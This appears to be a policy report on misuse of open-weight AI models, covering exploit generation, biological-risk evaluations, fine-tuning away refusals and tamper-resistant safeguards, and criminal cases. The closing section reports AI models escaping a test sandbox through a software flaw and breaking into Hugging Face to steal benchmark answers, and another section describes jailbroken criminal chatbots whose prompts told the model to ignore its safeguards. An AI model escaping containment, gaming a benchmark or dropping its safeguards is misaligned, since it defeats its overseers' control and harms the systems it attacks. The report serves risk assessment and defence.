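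In *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*, Lee (2026) used GLM-5.3 to turn repairs that were public but not yet shipped into working exploits for six Firefox releases. Each exploit cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. Even a user who installed every update on the day it appeared would have been vulnerable for a time. It is up to the browser's developer to shorten the delay between publishing a repair and shipping it, either by shipping repairs sooner or by keeping them out of the public code until the update is ready.

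Closed models pose this problem too. Anthropic's *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* found that the company's publicly available models could build Firefox exploits when it switched off their safeguards, though fewer than Mythos Preview could. The paper advised defenders to deploy patches faster. Anthropic can keep the safeguards on for public users, whereas anyone with a copy of GLM-5.3 can remove that model's safeguards and use it for attacks.

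A simple calculation shows when a permanent attack tool matters most. Suppose an exploit is ready on the day the update ships, and half of the remaining vulnerable devices install the update each week. The average device then stays vulnerable for:

*7 / ln 2 ≈ 10 days*

About 95 percent of that exposure falls within the first 30 days, so taking the model away from attackers after a month would prevent very little harm from this flaw, even if it were possible. Faster patching would help much more, since halving the time it takes half the devices to update would also halve the exposure.

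The result changes if some devices never update. Suppose 2 percent don't, perhaps because they are old routers or hospital machines that their manufacturers no longer support. Averaged over all devices, this group adds about 36 days of exposure per device over five years, compared with 10 days from all the others combined. A model that remains available for years is a serious problem for these devices, because an attacker can use it to build an exploit for an old flaw long after most people have forgotten the flaw. Even withdrawing the model would not remove exploits already written, which people can copy as easily as weights.

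Both figures concern a single flaw. Developers introduce new flaws all the time, and an attacker can point the same model at each new version of a program. Defenders can do this too, and they can examine their own code before releasing it. Those with access to closed models can also use stronger tools than the attackers have. But Zhang notes that an attacker needs only one successful exploit, while defenders have to guard against every one. AI tools that sometimes make mistakes are also more useful to an attacker, who can discard a failed exploit, than to an engineer who has to be sure that a repair won't stop a power station's control system from working.

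## Tests of altered models on biological tasks

Defences against disease take much longer to develop than fixes for software flaws, which companies can usually make within weeks. In January 2020, scientists published the genetic sequence of the Covid-19 virus, but mass vaccination in Europe and North America began only in December, and half the world's population had to wait until late 2021 for a first dose.

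Dangerous biological knowledge lasts longer than a software exploit, because facts about handling a microbe in a laboratory stay true for decades. A model that contains such facts could therefore remain dangerous as long as anyone keeps a copy.

The possible harm is also far larger. Suppose the chance of a deliberately caused pandemic is 1 in 1,000 a year and such a pandemic would kill 10 million people. That is an average of 10,000 expected deaths a year, and a release that raised the chance by a tenth would add 1,000 more for each year people used the model. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones, but they show how an increase too small for any experiment to detect could still matter a great deal. According to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, leading developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-enabled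 biological attack as a credible concern.

Testers can't ask anyone to make a weapon, so they measure related skills, such as answering questions about failed experiments or carrying out ordinary laboratory work. All the results below are therefore indirect.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

The released version of gpt-oss scored zero on one of OpenAI's biological tests because it refused to answer. That score doesn't measure what the model could do with the refusals removed. Before OpenAI published the weights, its researchers studied how dangerous a determined attacker could make the model (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*).

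The researchers imagined an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of at least $1 million, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. They then took the attacker's role, using OpenAI's best reinforcement learning methods. They first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests, which brought refusals close to zero without reducing its general abilities. They also trained it to search the web and answer biology questions.

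Wallace and colleagues compared the altered model with o3, a closed OpenAI model whose refusals they had also removed, and with three open-weight models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below its "High" level of biological risk, at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

On OpenAI's own four tests, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one and did worse on the other three. It did worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. The nonprofit SecureBio ran four more tests, on which the altered model did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with web access. It was generally the strongest of the open-weight models, though some of its leads were within the margin of error. When gpt-oss had no web access or extra training, another open-weight model scored close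 to it on most tests. OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that even the altered version did not reach the High level, and the company released the weights.

Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models for harm, so their comparison probably overstates the advance gpt-oss made. The altered model's result slightly below o3 is less reassuring than it sounds, because OpenAI was already treating a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology when it released gpt-oss. The altered model was therefore not far behind the company's most capable systems.

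The test also can't show what people will do with the weights later. Wallace and colleagues used simple tools and fairly small sets of training data, and they acknowledge that better software around the model, or further training on the documents OpenAI had filtered out, might raise its scores. A government laboratory could spend more than the attacker they imagined and hire specialists to prepare the data. Anyone can also connect the 2025 weights to search tools and agent software from 2026 or 2030. As with the cyberattack tests, the scores are therefore a minimum for what the model could do in later years.

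### Training a model to resist alteration

Wallace and colleagues could remove the refusals easily because refusal training changes which requests a model answers but leaves most of its knowledge in place. Researchers have tried to make such alterations harder with tamper-resistant training, which usually comes after the main training.

One such method, circuit breaking, disrupts the model's internal processing of harmful text. Let *h* be the activations of the original model and *h′* those of the protected one, for a harmless text *x* and a harmful text *z*. In simplified form, training reduces:

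*L = a · ‖h′(x) − h(x)‖ + b · max(0, cos(h′(z), h(z)))*

The first term preserves how the model handles harmless text. The second is zero once the activations for harmful text no longer point in their old direction, at which point the model tends to produce nonsense on the subject. The constants *a* and *b* weight the two terms. A related method, latent adversarial training, disturbs the activations in ways likely to provoke harmful answers and trains the model not to give them.

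These safeguards work reasonably well against people who can only send prompts, but much less well against people who can change the weights. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, cite more than half a dozen studies in which testers undid them within several hundred fine-tuning steps or fewer. The UK AI Security Institute's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* says that a few dozen training examples and a few minutes are enough. One well-known method simulates an attacker's fine-tuning during training, but outside testers found that it resisted real fine-tuning poorly and made the model's writing less fluent.

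The protection can also disappear by accident. O'Brien and colleagues took models protected by circuit breaking and fine-tuned them on ordinary Wikipedia text, and the safeguard quickly stopped working.

### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent a model from learning dangerous material in the first place. The team trained several 6.9-billion-parameter language models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. They trained one on all the data and the others on versions from which they had removed documents related to biological threats.

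The filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for terms on a blocklist and kept any document with fewer than two of them. A small classifier then sorted the flagged documents into those to keep and those to discard, using about 0.83 percent of the computing needed to train the model. The strictest version of the filter skipped the classifier and discarded every flagged document. These made up about 8.4 percent of the documents in the main training stage, and many were harmless.

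O'Brien and colleagues measured what the models had learned with WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of knowledge that is related to biological threats but fairly harmless in itself. A model can get 46 percent right by always choosing the longest of the four answers, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. Their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

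The researchers then attacked their own models by fine-tuning them on biological text. The filtered models substantially resisted the attack over 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much as models protected only after training. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not restore the missing knowledge.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) see the 10,000 steps as less of an obstacle. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, they treat that number as roughly what an attacker needs to recover the lost performance, and calculate that one such run takes about 10 hours on an Nvidia H200 processor, or $50. The 305 million tokens are about 0.06 percent of the model's original training data. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone able to run 100 steps could run a few thousand more at little extra cost.

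They expect the data to be the greater obstacle. The team that made the WMDP tests and their accompanying texts reported spending over $200,000, and assembling truly dangerous material would take rarer expertise. This is plausible, but nobody has measured how good an attacker's data would have to be. The obstacle also matters less if one capable group publishes its altered model, because everyone else can then download it.

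The filtered models could also use information in their prompts. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked against an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text. A filtered model connected to a search engine may therefore be more capable than its scores indicate.

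### Where filtering has done little

OpenAI had also filtered gpt-oss's training data, reducing several biological datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, which is about as good on general tests and had no such reduction, and found gpt-oss no worse at biology than expected. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of filtering. Still, the result makes sense, since a fact that appears in 20 documents will probably still appear in several after a developer removes half of them. O'Brien and colleagues, by contrast, removed nearly everything their blocklist caught. Casper and colleagues conclude that the success of filtering may depend on such details, which developers rarely publish.

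Filtering also does little to stop a model from being abusive or trying to comply with harmful requests. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model can learn such general tendencies from almost any text, while precise scientific facts come from a few documents. If they are right, filtering is better suited to preventing biological misuse than most other kinds. It is also better suited to biology than to hacking, where Moonshot's removal of cyberattack material from Kimi K3.1 Pro had only a modest effect.

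It is not known whether the method works on frontier models. Kimi K3 has about 400 times as many parameters as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and a very capable model might work out some missing facts from related ones.

### Models trained on DNA and proteins

Biologists also use specialised models trained on genetic or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. They can predict how a mutation will affect a protein, or propose new sequences for a drug or an enzyme. Developers usually publish the weights, and the models are small enough for a university group to run and alter. Some people could misuse them to make a virus more harmful, so developers have left out some of the training data. Evo 2's developers trained it on DNA but excluded the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group of organisms that includes animals, plants and fungi. The training data for the open version of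 ESM3, a protein model, omitted a large set of viral proteins.

Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, tested how well the exclusion of certain viruses from Evo 2's training data held up. After they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter version on some of the excluded viruses, it handled closely related species about as well as the harmless sequences it had originally learned from. The fine-tuning took less than one hour on an H100 processor and cost about $3. The improvement carried over poorly to more distant relatives, and in one case 2,000 steps of training produced no significant gain.

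Wei and colleagues then tested Evo 2's predictions about mutations in viruses that infect humans. The correlation between these predictions and laboratory measurements rose from 0.03 to 0.16 after 29 hours of fine-tuning, which cost about $116 in computing. The new correlation was close to that of an unfiltered protein model, but still weak. Evo 2 already contained some of the relevant information before fine-tuning, even though its developers had excluded the data.

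Nobody could say exactly how much the exclusion had achieved, because there was no unfiltered copy of Evo 2 for comparison. Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at AISI, avoided this problem by training matching protein models with and without viral data, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters. Filtering made the models worse at viral proteins and hardly changed their performance on others. The effect grew with model size, and from the smallest model to the largest, the filtered version improved only about 36 percent as much as the unfiltered one at predicting mutations in viral proteins, but 99 percent as much for other proteins. The 36 percent figure has a plausible range of 13 to 60 percent, and in a separate test a single family of viruses accounted for most of the lost performance.

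Fine-tuning on the missing proteins restored almost all of the lost performance. This took 12 to 20 hours on one H100 for the largest model, at a cost of $47 to $79. Smaller models took much less, so reversing the filter on a much larger model would presumably cost more. An attacker would also need the missing sequences, but many of these are in public databases kept for legitimate research. Filtering therefore seems to give less protection here than in language models, where an attacker may have to prepare the data.

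Making a working virus still takes much more than better predictions on a computer, and until recently people needed specialist skills to use these models. That is changing, according to *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape*, an analysis by the AI policy research centre GovAI. Agents based on language models can now carry out some design work on their own, which gives more people access to the tools and lets experts try far more designs.

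### The argument that open weights add little

Critics of these concerns make a strong case that publishing weights hardly changes the biological risk, because language models learn their biology from papers, textbooks and websites that anyone can read. The open-book experiment supports them in one respect. If a filtered model can answer a question only after somebody finds the right paper, that person could also have read the paper, as O'Brien and colleagues point out.

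Critics also argue that if skill is the real barrier, a model that explains every step helps very little, because skilled people can already find the information and unskilled people will fail even with it. Much laboratory knowledge is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and can't easily put it into words. A beginner may follow a written protocol exactly and still contaminate a sample or fail to notice that cells are dying. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, premises and trained scientists in the early 1990s, but its attempts at biological attacks still failed.

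On this view, a high score on a biology test shows only that a model was trained on the literature. By early 2025 such scores were very high. OpenAI's o3 did better than 94 percent of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, cites this result in explaining why researchers decided to test beginners in a real laboratory.

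### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to leading AI models and the internet, and 76 to have the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants worked without instruction on five tasks that modelled parts of producing a virus. The people who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

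The main measure was completion of three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) completed them. The researchers had expected about 40 percent with AI and 19 percent without. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 forecasters and specialists to predict the results. They also expected AI to help considerably, forecasting 27 percent with it and 12 percent without.

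This supports the critics, and so does some of what participants reported. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to hold an instrument. The models also made mistakes that beginners could not spot, especially in a task that involved analysing genetic sequences. As the weeks passed, the people using AI thought it had helped them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

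But the trial can't rule out a substantial benefit. So few people finished that the trial would have had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success. People with AI got further at 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and 69 percent of them grew cells successfully, compared with 55 percent of those without it. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

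The trial is also relevant to altered open-weight models, although participants used closed ones, because the companies had switched off the safety classifiers that normally screen conversations. Participants therefore had roughly the access that someone running an altered copy would have. The best open-weight models trail closed ones by months, and by late 2026 they have probably caught up with the models in the trial. A beginner using a good open-weight model today can therefore probably get at least as much help as Hong's participants did.

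Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain materials, which made their work easier than an attacker's. But they had only four hours of training in using AI, could not study at home and had to stop after eight weeks, which made their work harder.

### Work at a computer and work at a bench

AI helps beginners far more with biological work they can do on a computer. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices questions and programming tasks from eight sets, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Novices with AI also did better than experts without it on three of the four sets with expert results.

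The comparison with experts is somewhat unfair, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The larger effect is harder to dismiss, since even the low end of its plausible range is 2.63. The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so people who learn to use the models better could gain more. Nearly 90 percent of participants also reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards. This weakens the case against open weights a little, because the safeguards on hosted models evidently did not block much in 2025.

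Smaller trials fit the same pattern. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists an Anthropic laboratory trial with eight people that found no evidence of a benefit, and another trial in which Claude Opus 4 improved participants' results 2.53-fold. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's trials with its Claude 4 models showed a notable benefit for tasks related to acquiring biological weapons. Good planning doesn't replace laboratory work, but it can save months of failed attempts.

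Even the strongest models make mistakes when they plan experiments. *BenchBench-Cloning* (2026) tested whether AI models could design complete experiments in molecular cloning, a routine technique for copying pieces of DNA. GPT-6 Astra, the best of them, produced an acceptable protocol in 27 percent of attempts. With ten attempts at each task, it solved 72 percent of the tasks. It would have solved about 96 percent if every attempt had an independent 27 percent chance of success, so it must have failed repeatedly at some tasks. It usually had the basic knowledge but made errors of judgement, such as leaving out a control. A beginner might waste weeks on an experiment because of an omission that a trained biologist might notice and correct.

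People with some training may therefore gain more from AI than complete beginners. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, argues this about people with basic university-level biology, who can ask more precise questions and judge the answers. The review also reports that current frontier models can guide a user accurately through a demanding virology procedure, so Hong's result may already be out of date. If so, the argument that lack of skill is the main obstacle is weaker for graduate students than for complete beginners, who are the least likely to succeed anyway.

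GovAI's *Five lessons from having helped run an AI-Biology RCT* recommends starting pilot trials with experts now and repeating laboratory trials about every six months. It cautions that nobody yet knows whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's effect in the real world. An open-weight model can also be superseded before trial results are published. Hong and colleagues published their results about six months after their participants left the laboratory, while Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3's successor little more than three months after releasing K3's.

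## Observed use in fraud and other crime

Criminal cases show some of what people have done with altered models, which laboratory tests of possible uses do not. But investigators usually start with a victim, some messages and a payment, and many never learn which model the criminal used, if any. When somebody names a model, the quality of the evidence varies greatly. It may be a file from the criminal's computer, a prompt that a chatbot leaked, a hosting company's records, a seller's advertisement or a guess from the output.

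### Fraud

Criminals increasingly use generative AI to tailor scams to their victims and automate fraud, according to Europol's *Internet Organised Crime Threat Assessment (IOCTA) 2026*, as summarised in The Brussels Times' *Europol warns AI, encryption are reshaping cybercrime's dark web economy*. Americans reported losing $2.1 billion in 2025 to schemes that began on social media, about 70 percent of it to schemes on Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram, according to Federal Trade Commission figures relayed by ASIS, an association of security professionals. Official statistics don't show how much of the fraud involved generative AI, because victims can report where the first message reached them but can't tell whether a model wrote it.

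Most frauds in which the model is known involved hosted models, because the companies running those models identified their use. In August 2025 Anthropic described a Telegram bot, with more than 10,000 users a month, that used Claude to write emotionally convincing replies for romance scammers. The same report covered a criminal who used Claude to steal data from at least 17 organisations and then extort them. In June 2025 OpenAI reported banning accounts that used ChatGPT to write and translate offers of high pay for trivial online work, such as liking social media posts. The scammers, who were probably in Cambodia, eventually asked recruits for money.

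The tool used in voice and video fraud usually remains unknown. In January 2024 an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong joined a video call with what looked like the company's chief financial officer and several colleagues. All of them were fakes, which police believed the criminals had made from public recordings. The employee made 15 transfers worth about $25 million. In February 2025 callers using a cloned voice of Italy's defence minister, Guido Crosetto, asked wealthy Italians for money to free kidnapped journalists. Massimo Moratti, the former owner of the football club Inter Milan, sent nearly €1 million. Police later traced the money to a Dutch account and froze it without knowing what had produced the voice.

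Romance scammers also use fake video. In October 2024 Hong Kong police arrested 27 people whose group had taken about $46 million from victims, partly by using face-swapping software to appear as attractive women on video calls. Police seized computers and more than 100 phones, so they may well have found the software, but their public account focused on the people and the money.

Sometimes the only evidence that a forged identity document was made with AI is the seller's advertisement. The website OnlyFake sold pictures of false passports and driving licences for $15 and claimed to make them with "neural networks". In 2024, a 404 Media journalist used one to pass an identity check at a cryptocurrency exchange. This showed that the forgery worked, but not how the site had made it. A program that pastes a photo and a name into a template could produce much the same picture without AI.

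Nobody appears to have publicly tied any of these frauds to an open-weight model, but that is only weak evidence that fraudsters avoid such models. A small model on a laptop can write a phishing email or a friendly chat message, which takes much less ability than writing a browser exploit. Because these messages are easy to write, open weights probably add less to this kind of fraud than to hacking. A fraudster can already get usable text from a hosted service, often without mentioning a crime, or pay a person to write it. The harder parts are finding victims who will pay and bank accounts that can receive the money.

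### Malware that names its model

Malicious software sometimes contains the name of the model it uses, which is far better evidence of which model was used than the style of an email. In July 2025, Ukraine's computer emergency response team described LAMEHUG, a program that attackers had emailed to government bodies. It sent written instructions to Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, and the model returned commands for collecting information and documents from the infected computer. The team linked the attack, with moderate confidence, to the Russian state hacking group APT28.

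Attackers are confirmed to have used an open-weight model, Qwen, in the program LAMEHUG, but they reached it through Hugging Face's API instead of running it themselves. Every request therefore crossed servers that somebody else controlled, and Hugging Face could cancel the attackers' access keys, as it could with a closed model. If they had run the model on their own server, investigators could still have read its name in the program, but no outside company could have stopped the requests by cancelling a key.

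A month later, the security company ESET found ransomware called PromptLock that used OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which had been public for only about three weeks. The code again showed which model it used. ESET initially described it as the first known AI-powered ransomware, but researchers at New York University had written it as an experiment. The model had been identified correctly, but no criminal was involved, so anyone counting AI-assisted attacks needs to check both.

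### Chatbots sold to criminals

Some sellers offer criminals chatbots that supposedly answer anything. WormGPT, the first to become widely known, went on sale on an underground forum in June 2023. *WormGPT Variants Powered by Grok and Mixtral* (Simonovich, 2025) reports that it used GPT-J, an open-weight model with 6 billion parameters from the research group EleutherAI. Subscriptions generally cost €60 to €100 a month, and a private installation cost about €5,000. GPT-J was free and had no refusal training to remove, so customers were paying mainly for convenience and for any extra training the seller had done.

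On 8 August 2023 the journalist Brian Krebs named the person behind WormGPT, and its makers shut it down that day, blaming the publicity. They could end access so quickly because customers used WormGPT as a service. GPT-J stayed available to anyone who wanted to start another such service, and other sellers soon began using the WormGPT name.

Simonovich, who works for the security company Cato Networks, got access to two of these later products through Telegram. A seller called xzin0vich had advertised the first in October 2024 on BreachForums, an underground forum, and ran a Telegram channel for it with about 7,500 members. A seller called keanu had advertised the second there in February 2025. When asked, both chatbots wrote a phishing email and a script for stealing passwords from a Windows computer. Simonovich then used jailbreaks to make them reveal their system prompts.

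Keanu's chatbot answered that it ran on Grok, a model hosted by xAI. Its prompt instructed the model to play the WormGPT character and ignore Grok's safeguards. The seller had therefore built a wrapper, a program that passes customers' questions to another company's model along with its own instructions. A few days later, the prompt had changed to include an instruction not to reveal it. A wrapper like this doesn't need altered weights, and xAI could shut off the seller's account if it noticed the misuse.

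The prompt for xzin0vich's chatbot included an instruction not to answer like "the standard Mixtral model". Mixtral is an open-weight model from Mistral. The chatbot also gave details of its architecture that match Mixtral's, such as two experts per token and eight key-value heads. Simonovich concluded with high confidence that it was Mixtral, probably with further training on criminal material.

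The leaked prompt is good evidence that the chatbot used Mixtral, because the seller had no obvious reason to mention Mixtral in hidden instructions otherwise. The architectural details are weaker evidence. A model can't inspect its own configuration, so the details must have come from its training data or its prompt, or been guesses, and many other models also have eight key-value heads. A test like *Stemma*'s 160 multiple-choice queries would have been a useful check, since that test worked on most models even when their operators had changed the system prompt. The further training is inferred only from the chatbot's behaviour, which the prompt alone could explain.

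It is also not known where xzin0vich ran the model. Mixtral's weights are public, but commercial hosts also offer the model. If xzin0vich paid one of them, the host might have had records of the customers' questions and could have closed the account.

Chatbots sold to criminals are usually assembled from open-source models and other tools, according to CyberScoop. ASIS reports that Europol's 2026 assessment also describes criminals building language models without ethical limits, or adapting existing ones, and selling access to them. Neither statement includes a count, and sellers' descriptions of their products are unreliable. Xanthorox, a newer product, was advertised as a private model running on the seller's own servers. Google's threat researchers reported in February 2026 that it actually ran on several companies' commercial AI services, including Google's Gemini. Sellers have a reason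 to make such claims, because they can charge more for a secret custom model than for a jailbreak.

New products keep appearing, and the security company Rapid7 lists FraudGPT and KawaiiGPT among the successors to WormGPT. A new product may use the same model as an older one, and a seller can switch models without telling customers, so the number of brands is a poor measure of how many altered models criminals use.

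### Synthetic sexual imagery

The strongest evidence that offenders prefer open models concerns images of child sexual abuse. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British organisation, looks for this material and works to have it removed. In 2025 its analysts assessed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos as realistic depictions of child sexual abuse, according to the IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026). Of these, 3,443 were videos, compared with 13 in 2024. Analysts put 65 percent of the AI videos in the most severe legal category, compared with 43 percent of other criminal videos.

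bdnews24's *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026) reports that 6,310 AI-generated images were assessed as illegal in the first half of 2026, 40 percent more than the roughly 4,500 in all of 2025. The monthly rate was about 2.8 times that of 2025.

Part of the increase from 13 videos to 3,443 could come from changes in detection. IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* explains that the number of videos depends partly on where analysts look and what the public reports. The foundation also notes that open-source video models became much more widely available in 2025, which is a plausible cause of the increase, although the timing alone can't prove it. AI-generated images are also undercounted, because analysts record an image as AI-generated only if its source or metadata indicates this. As the images become more realistic, analysts probably count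 more of them as photographs.

The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) calls open-source systems the "tool of choice" for offenders who generate child sexual abuse material. Its analysts read dark web forums where members advise each other against hosted services, because a company might keep records and identify them. Some forums ban anyone who tries to use these services. In December 2025, one forum offered 202 models, including some trained to reproduce the faces of known victims. An earlier IWF report described one offender who shared links to models of 128 victims.

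This is direct evidence of what one group of offenders prefers and why, but it is less informative about everyone else. People who visit such forums care about anonymity more than most, and a person who uses a hosted service alone may never discuss it there. In January 2026 one forum member shared 16 images and said they came from Grok Imagine, xAI's hosted image tool. Analysts judged three of them illegal under UK law but could not confirm how the person had made them.

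A study reported by the Guardian in January 2026 estimated that Grok, a hosted tool, had made about 3 million sexualised images of adults and children in 11 days. xAI could change that service for everyone at once. Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5 from Hugging Face in 2024, but some offenders still use it.

Image files sometimes contain metadata naming the model, software and adapters that produced them. Analysts can identify the tools much more reliably from this metadata than from the picture, but offenders can remove or falsify the metadata. Police sometimes establish the method from a suspect's equipment and dealings. Hugh Nelson, who was convicted in Britain in 2024, had used an AI function in Daz 3D, a commercial computer graphics program, to turn ordinary photographs of children into abuse images, some of which he sold.

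In larger investigations, police may identify who distributed the images without publishing which model made them. In February 2025, Europol supported an operation in 19 countries against a group that distributed abuse material generated entirely by AI. Police identified 273 suspects and arrested 25. Europol said the lack of national laws on such material had made the investigation exceptionally difficult.

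### Extortion with fake images

Extortionists can now threaten someone with a fake intimate picture made from an ordinary photograph, instead of needing a real one. The Internet Watch Foundation has received reports from girls whose pictures extortionists had altered with AI to make them appear naked. In February 2024 it also found a manual of more than 210 pages on blackmailing children, which suggested using AI in this way. The reports don't identify the models used.

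More children are reporting fake sexual images of themselves. Report Remove, a British service for people under 18, received 420 reports in the first half of 2026 in which the child believed the image was fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK*. Some may have been made with ordinary editing software. The figures also include images that classmates made to humiliate someone, so they can't be used as a count of extortion.

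IWF's *'Sextortion' Reports Hit Record High Among UK Under 18s* says that reports of sexual extortion in 2026 had already passed the 2025 total by October, and that 95 percent involved boys. Girls appeared in 97 percent of the AI-generated images in which analysts recorded the child's sex in 2025, so the two sets of figures seem to describe largely different victims. Much sexual extortion of boys begins when a stranger persuades them to send a real picture, which requires no image model. It would be a mistake to attribute the whole increase to AI, let alone to open weights.

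### Terrorist plots

Tech Against Terrorism keeps a tracker of real plots and attacks in which people used AI as an operational assistant. By July 2026 it listed more than 30 cases, involving at least 11 tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. Those deaths might have occurred without AI, since an attacker may have asked a chatbot for something that a search engine would also have found.

These totals don't separate open-weight models from hosted ones, so they can't show which kind terrorists use more. In one of the best-known attacks of this type, a soldier blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas on 1 January 2025. Police said he had asked ChatGPT, a hosted model, about explosives while planning the attack. If an attacker asked the same questions of a model on a laptop, the evidence would be mainly on that laptop, and a fire or disk encryption could keep investigators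 from recovering it.

Trackers also record cases late. Prosecutors may not mention a model until months or years after the attacker used it, so a list from July 2026 provides little evidence about the use of models released that summer.

### Why the cases can't be compared

The cases above differ in who identified the model and how.

| Case | Model | Where it ran | Evidence for the identification |
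|---|---|---|---|
| Romance-scam bot | Claude | Hosted | Anthropic's own investigation |
| Fake job offers | ChatGPT | Hosted | OpenAI's own investigation |
| Arup video call | Unknown | Unknown | None published |
| OnlyFake documents | Unknown | Unknown | Seller's claim to use neural networks |
| LAMEHUG | Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, open-weight | Through Hugging Face's API | Name in the malware's code |
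| Keanu's WormGPT | Grok | Hosted | Chatbot's answers and leaked prompt |
| Xzin0vich's WormGPT | Mixtral, open-weight | Unknown | Leaked prompt and chatbot's answers |

A hosting company can find misuse in its logs and report it publicly, but private use leaves no such record. To identify a privately run model, investigators need to find the computer it ran on, or happen to find a leaked prompt or the model's name in some code. Hosted models will therefore be overrepresented in published cases, even if criminals use hosted and privately run models equally often.

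The size of this bias matters a great deal. Let *C*ₕ be the number of published cases involving hosted models and *C*ₗ the number involving locally run ones. Let *d*ₕ and *d*ₗ be the chances that somebody identifies the model and publishes the case. The estimated ratio of local to hosted misuse is then:

*(Cₗ / Cₕ) × (dₕ / dₗ)*

Published cases are not enough to estimate how often criminals use local models compared with hosted ones, because nobody has measured how much the detection rates differ. Suppose there are 30 published cases involving hosted models and 3 involving local ones. Criminals use local models about a fifth as often as hosted ones if investigators are twice as likely to identify a hosted model, but twice as often if investigators are 20 times as likely to identify it.

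Other biases can make open models' share of misuse look larger. IWF's analysts watch forums where offenders share open models, so they see more of that activity than of private requests to a hosted service. Hosted providers also miss some misuse and choose which cases to publish, perhaps to show that their monitoring works without alarming customers.

LAMEHUG's operators used an open-weight model hosted by a company that could have monitored them. Counting cases only by whether a model's weights are public would group this one with the use of models on private machines, even though investigators' chances of noticing the two are very different.

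Police could reduce the uncertainty by recording which models they find on seized computers, even when the prosecution doesn't need the information. Full forensic examinations in a random sample of fraud investigations would be more useful. The sample would cover only people the police had caught, and careful criminals might be harder to catch and more likely to run models locally. But it would include models that no hosting company can see.

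### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). The agent uploaded a malicious dataset that exploited two weaknesses in the dataset-processing software. It then stole passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal computer clusters over a weekend. Hugging Face found no sign that the agent had tampered with public models.

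Hugging Face's investigators first gave a log of more than 17,000 events from the attack to leading hosted models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which contained real attack commands and exploit code. These safeguards couldn't distinguish investigators from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, Z.ai's open-weight model, on its own machines to reconstruct the attack. The company says this took hours instead of the usual days. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the log on the company's systems.

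Hugging Face couldn't tell from this evidence which model had attacked it. It thought the model could have been either a jailbroken hosted model or an open-weight model without restrictions. Five days later, OpenAI (2026) reported that its own models had carried out the attack during an internal test. GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype, both with reduced refusals, had been working on ExploitGym, a benchmark of hacking tasks. They escaped from their isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw and attacked Hugging Face to steal the benchmark's answers.

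No criminal was involved, but the case shows the problem investigators face. They had thousands of recorded actions and still needed the model's developer to identify the model. If a criminal had carried out the same attack with a privately run copy of GLM-5.2, Z.ai would have had no records that could solve the case, and Hugging Face might still not know which model was used.

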